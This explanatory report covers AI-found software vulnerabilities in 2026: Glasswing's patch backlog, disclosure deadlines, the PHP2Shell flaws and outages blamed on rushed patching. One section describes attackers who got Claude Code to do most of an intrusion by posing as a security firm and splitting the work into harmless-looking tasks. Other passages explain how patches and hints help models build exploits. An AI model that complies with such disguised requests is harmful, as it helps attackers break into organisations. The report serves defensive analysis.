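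*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, sorts systems in much the same way. Phones, web browsers and major internet services are easy to test and patch, so AI should eventually make them safer. Fridges, industrial equipment and other connected devices may have flaws that are easy to find but hard or impossible to patch. In large cloud systems, where thousands of services interact, it is often difficult to tell whether a suspected flaw is real. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting systems that are hard to patch or test behind strict, constantly updated barriers, the kind of defence Lohn's model supports.

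Which side gains more also depends on how many machines one piece of work can protect or endanger. An attacker can use a single flaw against every company that runs the affected program. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had an advantage for decades, and that defenders should copy them by concentrating on measures that protect many users at once. AI makes this approach more attractive, because one thorough search of a widely used library can benefit everyone who uses it. The approach helps less with a program that a company wrote for itself, because nobody else will search the code on the company's behalf, although attackers may never see it.

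In his essay with Raghavan, Schneier expects defenders to win "eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant hacks. He adds in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that flaws seem easier to find and exploit than to find and fix, which makes the near future more dangerous. His long-term optimism depends on AI learning both to repair code and to write it securely.

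This is compatible with Murphy and Stone's pessimism, because Murphy and Stone mostly discuss different victims. A browser company with thousands of engineers may already be close to the point where more AI helps it more than it helps its attackers, but a water company with 20-year-old control software may never reach that point. Each flaw that disappears from browsers and phones also gives attackers another reason to target the water company instead.

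## Why are flaws found faster than they are fixed?

An AI system can find a flaw in hours, but the software becomes safer only after people check the finding, write and release a patch, and install it on the affected machines. Project Glasswing provides the best public record of how long this takes, because Anthropic publishes counts for several of the stages.

These counts cover only the open-source software that Anthropic searched itself. The companies in the programme also search their own products, mostly without publishing the results. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters story, puts the programme's total at over 100,000 flaws between April and July 2026. Outsiders can't check how many of those the companies have fixed.

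### From candidate to patch

The May figures below are Anthropic's, which an Oracle engineer copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
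| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, maintainers patched roughly three flaws a day, while the number reported grew by 21 a day. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real backlog is somewhat smaller because some reports are false alarms.

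Most of the candidates have never reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one. That leaves about 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

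### Why do the published counts of fixes differ?

Depending on the source, the number of Glasswing flaws that maintainers have fixed is 75, 97, 217 or 629. All four figures are accurate, but they count different things:

| Fixes | What the figure counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | High- and critical-severity flaws patched by 22 May | 530 such flaws reported to maintainers |
| 97 | Flaws of any severity patched by 22 May | 1,596 reported to maintainers |
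| 217 | Entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November | 7,349 entries |
| 629 | Flaws of any severity patched by 2 November | 5,087 reported to maintainers |

The 629 and 217 figures date from the same day, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated the 629 on 30 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger: 4,866 entries that Anthropic has reported, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087, so the two records cover essentially the same reports and differ only in how many they list as patched.

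According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, the 217 flaws marked "fixed" are among the 629 that have a patch. The other 412 aren't yet marked "fixed", possibly because Anthropic normally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, and leaves the ledger entry unchanged until then. Whatever the reason, 629 is the better count of patches. VulnCheck's list of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic also suggests that 217 is too low.

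Most of the 7,349 ledger entries show little more than a date, a severity rating and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the full report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches. VulnCheck's description of all the entries as "made public" is therefore misleading. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so VulnCheck was also wrong to treat the duplicates as evidence that outsiders keep rediscovering these flaws.

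### Is the programme failing?

VulnCheck thinks 217 fixes for 37,966 candidate findings looks like "a staggering failure", and notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November while the number of fixes in the ledger rose by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick notes that VulnCheck's article ends by advertising the company's products. This gives VulnCheck a reason to present the numbers harshly, but doesn't make them wrong. Dividing fixes by all candidates is especially unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the flaws they knew about, 12% have been fixed, compared with 0.6% of all candidates.

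VulnCheck makes a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's true-positive rate, the share of checked reports that turn out to be real, which had risen to 94.2%. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed. It also counts bugs as real if somebody had already reported them, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix them because the code isn't normally reachable. The share of reports worth a maintainer's time is probably much lower. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

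In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written in June, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The ledger partly addresses this objection, because Anthropic can no longer invent or quietly change a finding after the fact. But outsiders still can't judge the quality of the thousands of findings whose details remain secret.

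Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May. One was that maintainers still had most of their 90 days to act. This was reasonable then but explains little now, because the 90 days for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no patch.

Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. It uses Claude to look for these silent fixes, but nobody knows how many it misses. Even if the true number of patches were twice Anthropic's count, three quarters of the reported flaws would still be unpatched.

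The remaining explanation, and the most convincing of the three, is that Anthropic's reports added to the load on people who already had too much to do. VulnCheck largely agrees. It said in June that companies' security response teams and open-source projects were overwhelmed with reports. But VulnCheck blames Anthropic for creating work that others have to do, while Anthropic argues that someone will soon find these flaws anyway.

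Missing the deadline used to be less common. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, found that developers had met its deadline for fixing 95.5% of the flaws it had ever reported. But many of those developers worked for large companies with paid security staff, and Project Zero had reported about 2,000 flaws over several years, while Anthropic has reported more than twice as many in well under a year.

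### What do people still have to do?

Before a flaw can be fixed, someone has to reproduce it, a job that Anthropic mostly gives to six outside firms. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people reviewed some 6,000 candidates in about six months. At that rate of 1,000 a month, the 28,000 still waiting in November would take more than two years. Hiring more firms would only move the backlog to the maintainers, who can't be hired in the same way.

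The maintainer then judges how serious the flaw is. That depends on how people use the software, which a model can only estimate from the code. A serious flaw may justify an emergency release, while a minor one can wait for the next planned version. Reports that turn out not to be serious also take time to judge. For example, curl's developers spent hours on five reports and accepted one.

Designing the fix is often harder than it looks. In the echo program that stood in for Heartbleed, the safe patch discards any request whose number is larger than the word's length. A programmer in a hurry might discard every request whose number differs from the length. This also stops the leak, and it passes a test that sends "apple" with 500. But some older devices might send "apple" with 3 because they only need the first three letters back. The hasty patch would reject their requests, and the maintainer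 might not know they exist.

Finally, the maintainer has to release the patch, which may involve several organisations. A flaw in a library affects every product that contains it, so each product needs its own update. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* quotes Project Zero's point that users are protected only when they install a patch, not when one company passes it to another. A release also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a maintainer who publishes before the other companies are ready puts those companies' customers at risk.

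Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out the 455 of 530 flaws that had not yet been patched, including those that will wait longest for a patch. The figure suggests that maintainers can usually fix a serious flaw within a few weeks once they start on it, and that most of the delay comes before they start.

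### Can AI write the patches?

An obvious solution is to have the models that find flaws write the fixes too. Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports when it can, and in the AI Cyber Challenge the systems patched most of the planted flaws they found.

The difficulty is knowing which patches to accept. In the later tests on that contest's planted flaws, about four in ten AI-written patches passed every automatic check and were still wrong. A maintainer who received ten such patches would have no quick way to tell which four to reject, so somebody has to read all ten. Reading them is faster than writing them, but it still takes a person who understands the code. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even at an error rate of 5% a careful maintainer would have to read every patch to catch the bad ones.

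Good tests reduce how much human review a machine-written patch needs. A project whose tests cover nearly everything its users depend on can accept such a patch with more confidence than one that tests only the common cases, and a machine-checked proof would be better still. Many volunteer projects have neither thorough tests nor proofs, so the projects with the fewest people to review patches may also be the ones where review matters most.

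### Why companies fix their own code faster

Some organisations patch AI-found flaws quickly. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and suggests fixes, had used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source findings. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November.

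Anthropic says this is because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company can order its staff to drop other work. The person who finds the flaw may sit next to the person who fixes it, so nobody needs to write a report for strangers, agree an embargo or wait for a reply. The company also knows who uses the code. A patch that changes how an internal billing system behaves will affect a few colleagues, whereas a change to curl could affect thousands of applications that curl's developers have never heard of.

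The comparison still exaggerates the difference. Nobody has published how many companies produced the 2,100 patches, how serious the flaws were or how many other flaws the tool found but the companies haven't fixed. An "issue" in a company's own systems may be as minor as a password that staff should have changed. No one outside the companies checked that the patches were correct. But even if only one in ten of the 2,100 patches fixed a flaw comparable to the open-source ones, the companies would have been fixing such flaws about three times as fast as open-source projects.

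### Maintainers ask for fewer reports

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down so they had time to design patches. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives free, regular scans to projects that sign up. The results go straight to the maintainers, without prior review by Anthropic or an outside firm. Anthropic presents the service as a faster option for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

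KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues that this solves Anthropic's problem by moving the checking to maintainers, but may not solve the maintainers' problem. The criticism is fair for any project that joins without the staff to check the results, as curl's experience with its 45 reports suggests. But joining is voluntary, and some maintainers want even unreviewed reports. By October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of these to projects that asked for them in bulk. The November total is lower, at 3,225, because Anthropic had since found many duplicates among the reports and stopped counting those. Maintainers may have spent time on the duplicates before Anthropic noticed them.

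The large number of reports has also changed how some projects handle secrecy. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues since 26 October. Embargoes make more work for maintainers because fewer people can help with a secret problem. For these flaws, curl's developers evidently think getting help matters more than secrecy.

KIberblick also runs its own small AI search. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainer could reproduce, and says 80% now have a fix. KIberblick has an obvious stake in this comparison, and each project received only eight reports on average. Still, the result suggests that maintainers fix most of what they receive if the reports are few and well prepared.

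Large companies have begun to pay for help. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), around 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June 2026, a shared team that handles vulnerability reports for important open-source projects. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* mentions $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but not a maintainer's salary. If the main shortage is of people who know the code, the donations may help more than the credits, despite being a much smaller sum.

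### A patch that nobody installs

Even a good patch protects only the machines that have installed it. Phones and browsers mostly update themselves. Companies are slower because they have to find out which of their machines run the affected software, test the new version with their other programs and choose a time when a restart will cause the least disruption. Patching is slow even for flaws that attackers are known to use. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that these typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

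Attackers were widely exploiting a 2026 flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage large numbers of virtual computers, about five days after the patch was released. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, advised its readers to look for intruders as well as install the patch, since a patch doesn't remove anyone already inside.

Some systems will never get the patch. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the product, or the device may have no way to receive an update. A hospital scanner might run only on an old version of Windows, and the hospital may need the maker's approval before it changes anything. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. The owners can put such a system on a separate network, turn off the features that contain the flaw or buy a replacement.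 All three are slower and more expensive than installing a patch, and the number of known flaws in the old system keeps growing in the meantime.

The number of patches is growing too. Microsoft releases most of its fixes once a month. In November 2026 it fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The Stack described an earlier record of nearly 1,000 fixes, 121 of them critical. It's hard to say how much of the growth is due to AI. In May, Microsoft credited its own AI system with finding only 16 of that month's flaws (SANS, 2026), but outsiders with AI tools also report flaws to the company.

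A customer doesn't have to install 1,200 separate patches, because Microsoft combines the fixes for each product into one update. This saves work, but it also means that a company can't easily take one fix and leave out another that causes trouble. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a program that a company depends on. An update with 60 fixes then has a 0.6% chance of breaking something, and one with 1,200 fixes has an 11% chance:

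```
chance that an update breaks something = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(number of fixes)
```

A company that installed every monthly update without testing would expect trouble about once in 14 years at a rate of 0.6%, and more than once a year at 11%. The real difference is smaller because few companies run everything Microsoft makes, but companies still have more reason to test updates, and attackers are giving them less time to do it.

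### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several important American computer systems failed within about a week. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams went down, leaving some customers without access for days. A fault grounded flights nationwide for hours. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their accounts, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its internal classified network. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports failures at Apple's App Store and United Airlines.

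Many people suspected an attack. The Washington Sun then reported that bank executives and NSA officials had told members of Congress that organisations had instead overwhelmed their own systems by rushing to patch vulnerabilities AI had found. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

One plausible reason is that installing patches can disrupt working systems. A patch to a central system may need a restart, and other programs may depend on the behaviour it changes. If staff install 50 patches in a night and something fails, they have to work out which patch caused the failure before they can remove it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for AI-found flaws were causing system failures.

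The evidence that patches caused the outages is thinner than the number of news stories suggests. The extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) shows that the Washington Sun relied on three sources and that several other outlets repeated its story. The experts in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) called the connection likely, which is weaker than saying that patches were the cause. Bank executives also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because fixing software too quickly is less embarrassing than neglecting it or letting in a hacker. A technical report that named the patch and the program it broke would be much better evidence.

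At first, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no sign of a coordinated attack, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the incidents were linked, according to Ibbetson (2026), in *Inside the secret briefings*. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent" certain that the cause was not a cyberattack, and blamed new technology on top of very old computer systems. But Rubio also said that patching sometimes caused short-term disruption, and by 24 November officials were blaming the push to fix flaws, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

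These statements conflict less than they seem to. If a bank and an airline each install a bad patch in the same week, the failures share no technical cause or attacker, but both may have happened because the organisations felt they had to hurry. Some of the failures may also have had nothing to do with patches. Large systems break down in ordinary months too, and after the first few failures people were looking for more.

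Even if the account is right, the organisations may have been right to hurry. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $10 million and an outage $1 million. A patch installed without testing has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and three days of testing would halve that chance, saving $10,000 on average. If the chance of a break-in through the flaw is 0.01% a day, three days' delay costs only $3,000 on average, and the company should test. If AI raises that chance to 0.1% a day, the delay costs $30,000, and the company should install the patch at once and accept the higher risk of an outage.

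Companies can make this choice easier. They can install a patch on a few machines first and watch them for several hours, keep a copy of the old version ready, or update internet-facing systems before the others. In July, IST, a US policy institute, held a panel that included a manager from Microsoft. The panellists thought the weak points might be human oversight, patching schedules and policy incentives rather than the AI models.

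### Should the embargo be shorter?

The usual limit for an embargo has long been 90 days. Project Zero, for example, has given developers 90 days to produce a patch and, if they meet the deadline, has given users another 30 days to install it (Willis, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic and Google both announced shorter limits.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the new periods for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027:

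| | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| High- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Unanswered report goes to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

Project Zero will shorten its disclosure deadline more gradually, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

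Anthropic argues that the old limit rested on two assumptions that no longer hold. One was that people had to write every fix themselves, but models can now help. The other was that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure.

Herr and his co-authors found in 2017 that someone else discovered about 20% of Android flaws within 90 days. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, the 30-day figure is about 7%. Shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 would then spare users a risk of roughly 13% that another person, possibly an attacker, finds the flaw while they remain unprotected. If AI has raised the 90-day figure to 50%, the 30-day figure is about 21%, and the shorter embargo would spare users a risk of roughly 29%.

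But they gain this only if the patch arrives sooner. If the 30 days run out with no patch, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, including those who would never have found it. So the new limit helps if it makes maintainers work faster, and does harm if they were already working as fast as they could. The Glasswing figures are worrying because they include serious reports that are past even the 90-day deadline and still secret. Anthropic is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already outlasted a limit three times as long as the new one.

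A deadline can still change which flaws people fix first. If a serious flaw takes two weeks of work and spends the rest of the time in a queue, a maintainer can meet the 30-day limit by moving it to the front. Less serious flaws will then wait longer, which is probably the right trade-off. This stops working when a project has too many serious flaws to fix in a month.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for some of these problems. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. The new periods don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to those findings.

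Users also have 15 fewer days between the patch and the full details. This probably harms them less than it seems to, because a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw from the patch alone. Companies that take three months to install a patch would have missed the old limit as well. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, Anthropic says it will agree a separate timetable with the maker. Such an agreement can delay publication, but it can't stop another finder with a similar model from publishing first, or an attacker from finding and using the flaw.

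## How have attackers used AI, and what harm has followed?

Slow patching does harm only if attackers exploit the delay. To judge whether they do, we need to count discovered flaws, attempted attacks and successful attacks separately, because attackers may never exploit a discovered flaw, or may try and fail. AI has clearly increased the discovery of flaws and seems to have increased attempted attacks, but there is much weaker evidence that successful attacks have increased in proportion.

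### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The most public test so far involved PHP, the programming language used by roughly three quarters of websites whose language is known. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, anyone on the internet could use them to run code on a web server without logging in.

PHP limits the memory each request can use. In the first flaw, if a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete. In the second, an error at the wrong moment left PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

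People had noticed the first problem before AI found it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer saw the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or adding new ways to crash a server. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

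AI added a way to exploit the problem. The dates below come mainly from the Foundation and from AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), which relays accounts from Amazon and the security firms Calif and Wiz.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 1 August | Calif finds the flaws with the help of a language model |
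| 11 August | Calif tells the PHP developers, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 16 October | The White House learns of the problem |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak, and attack attempts follow within hours |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, and governments take websites offline |
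| 27 October | The first confirmed successful exploit becomes public |
| 19 November | News of seven more critical PHP flaws, including a gap in the October fix |

Wiz used its own AI research tool together with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz thought the flaws would have been extraordinarily complicated for a human attacker to exploit. The Foundation had also arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but doesn't credit it with the discovery.

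PHP's developers released a fix 71 days after Calif's report. That is within the traditional 90-day embargo, but the 30-day limit that Anthropic will use from January would have expired on 10 September, nearly six weeks before the release.

### How the embargo broke

Amazon's "honeypot" is a decoy machine that exists only to attract and record attacks. The attempt on 17 October came from an anonymous internet address, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Both are plausible. Three teams had reported the problem within two weeks in August, so attackers could have found it too. By mid-October, web hosts and software distributors also had advance copies of the patch, so there were many places to steal the details from.

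*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The first recorded attempt to exploit them came 77 days after Calif's discovery, which supports the claim. But the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and an attacker who used them sparingly might have left no trace.

The secrecy then failed in several ways. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes one person who broke the embargo without knowing about it. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets and then deleted it, but copies spread, according to Greig's (2026) *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Early on 21 October,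 the software distributor Chainguard released copies of PHP containing the fix, ahead of everyone else. The Foundation accuses Chainguard of disregarding weeks of coordination. Chainguard did not reply to Greig's questions.

The PHP developers brought the release forward by a day. They couldn't release it sooner because they were still packaging the fix, so for most of a day attackers knew that PHP had a critical flaw and ordinary users could do nothing except take their websites offline.

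The Netherlands closed a large number of government sites early on 21 October, and Belgium, Germany, France and Finland followed, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen*. Healthcare and news sites also went offline. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own site, Wikipedia's operator shut down some systems, and the Internet Archive was briefly unavailable. These shutdowns, which defenders chose as a precaution, are the most widespread documented harm from PHP2Shell. They were probably sensible, because nobody knew that day how soon a working exploit would appear.

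### What damage did attackers do?

Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security firm TLP:Black, told Reuters that attackers would break into every web server that lacked the fix. The internet company Cloudflare saw attempted break-ins rise from thousands before the release to millions afterwards.

Reports of what those attempts achieved seem to contradict each other. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that on 21 October the security firm watchTowr had seen attack tools written with AI, but no successful attack. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported "large-scale evidence of exploitation". On 23 October, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported "limited success". Most of the disagreement probably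 arises because security firms often use the word "exploitation" for attempts. Amazon wrote that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaws, but also that it was unclear whether the attempts it had seen before the release would have worked on a real website.

The first confirmed success became public on 27 October. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reports that an attacker had run code on a decoy belonging to the AI company Perplexity. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel called this the "highest-quality confirmation" so far. The attack proved that at least one attacker had a working exploit, but it put no customers or secrets at risk because the target was a decoy.

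The next day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in a campaign against targets in four countries. The victims reportedly included a network connected to the US government. If the report is right, this is the worst known attack using these flaws, and it looks like espionage rather than the indiscriminate crime that people had feared. However, there is much less public evidence for it than for the decoy case, and it is difficult to trace an attack to a particular country.

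Mass break-ins had not happened by the end of October, according to both SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and Whittaker, who had expected them. Whittaker says this is because the flaws were hard to exploit and because the embargo let the largest hosting companies prepare their patches in advance. The second reason matters more for policy, because it means that ten weeks of secrecy did protect people even though the last day went badly.

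The danger has not passed, because many servers will never receive the official fix. PHP's developers support only version 8.2 and later. Censys, a firm that scans the internet, found that 1.5 million (58%) of the 2.6 million machines that reported a PHP version were running an unsupported one. A VirusTotal analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) had an unsupported version. The true number may be higher because many servers don't reveal their version. Some of the machines in both counts may not be vulnerable, since that also depends on how the operator has set up PHP, and developers have adapted the fix for some older versions.

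Even operators who patched at once weren't entirely safe. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete. PHP's developers had argued over the October fix for two years and then finished it in ten weeks.

AI's role in the attacks remains unclear. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI were all working on defence. Some attackers used AI to write tools that didn't work, and nobody has shown whether the successful attackers used it.

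### Why a fix or a rumour helps attackers

A patch can show attackers where a flaw is, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and the changed lines are usually at or near the mistake. Attackers have done this for decades, and researchers had partly automated it long before language models. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches alone.

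A rumour contains much less information, but it can still save an attacker most of the cost of searching. Suppose that a thorough AI search of one program costs $20,000, about as much as the search of OpenBSD, and that one program in ten contains a flaw as serious as the attacker wants:

| What the attacker knows | Average cost of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 |
| This program has such a flaw | $20,000 |
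| The flaw is in a particular fiftieth of the code | $400 |
| Which lines the patch changed | Almost nothing |

The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for real programs. The first hint saves the most money, because the attacker then knows which program is worth searching. The leaked CVE numbers and PHP's public warning to prepare for an urgent update together gave such a hint. Calif's video also showed that the exploit worked and what it worked on. Chainguard's early release revealed the fix itself, though only in compiled form, which is less of an obstacle now that models can work out what compiled programs do.

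Rumours also used to be useful to very few people, because an attacker needed to know PHP's internals well and be free to spend the week following one up. Now anyone with access to a capable model can start the search within the hour, and hundreds of people can do so at once.

There is some experimental evidence of how much a hint helps a model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to exploit 15 publicly known flaws. The model succeeded on 13 when it was given the public description of each flaw, but on only one without the descriptions. Today's models are far better at finding flaws unaided, so the gap is probably smaller for them, but they can also do more with a vaguer description.

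PHP2Shell shows that turning a hint about a flaw into a working exploit can still take much work. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) analyses traffic to the security firm's own decoys. The first request that looked like an exploit arrived at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the patch. But the decoys couldn't be exploited, so they recorded only what people tried. The Foundation examined several supposed exploits that were circulating that evening and found none that worked. Almost a week passed before anyone confirmed a success. A simpler flaw, such as the missing check in Heartbleed, might have been exploited without such a delay.

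### Attacks in which AI did most of the work

The best-documented AI-driven attacks are ones that AI companies reported after catching people misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands were above $500,000.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a larger operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm and gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, including exploring networks, testing for weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting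 stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The attackers broke into only a small number of their targets.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic could read what the attackers had asked Claude to do, so it is a very good source on how they used the model. It is a weaker source on what happened inside the victims' networks, and outsiders can't check its account of either. Some security researchers complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would help others look for the same intruders. The 80–90% figure measures only the amount of work, and the ten minutes a person may spend choosing the right target could matter more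 than a thousand automated steps.

The attackers in both campaigns mostly used existing hacking tools and stolen passwords, and neither campaign relied on new flaws in carefully tested software. Checking a library like curl with AI would not have helped these victims, who needed better password controls and someone watching for intruders.

In a case more directly relevant to AI code auditing, Google reported in May 2026 a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. One case doesn't show how common such exploits are, and criminals have reason to hide any others. In November 2026 the FBI also warned about an attack framework called ARTEX. The warning is good evidence that the authorities consider the tool dangerous, but it doesn't show how often attacks using it succeed.

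### How many flaws do attackers exploit?

Discoveries of software flaws have surged recently, but the available counts don't show a similar surge in break-ins. If attackers exploited a fixed share of all known flaws, break-ins would already have surged too.

VulnCheck counts two exploited flaws among the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, which is about what we would expect if attackers treated AI-found flaws like any others. At the 0.23% exploitation rate that Google saw in 2026, 442 flaws would produce one exploited flaw on average, with roughly a 27% chance of two or more. So the count is no evidence that AI-found flaws are especially harmless, although VulnCheck and Google may count exploitation differently.

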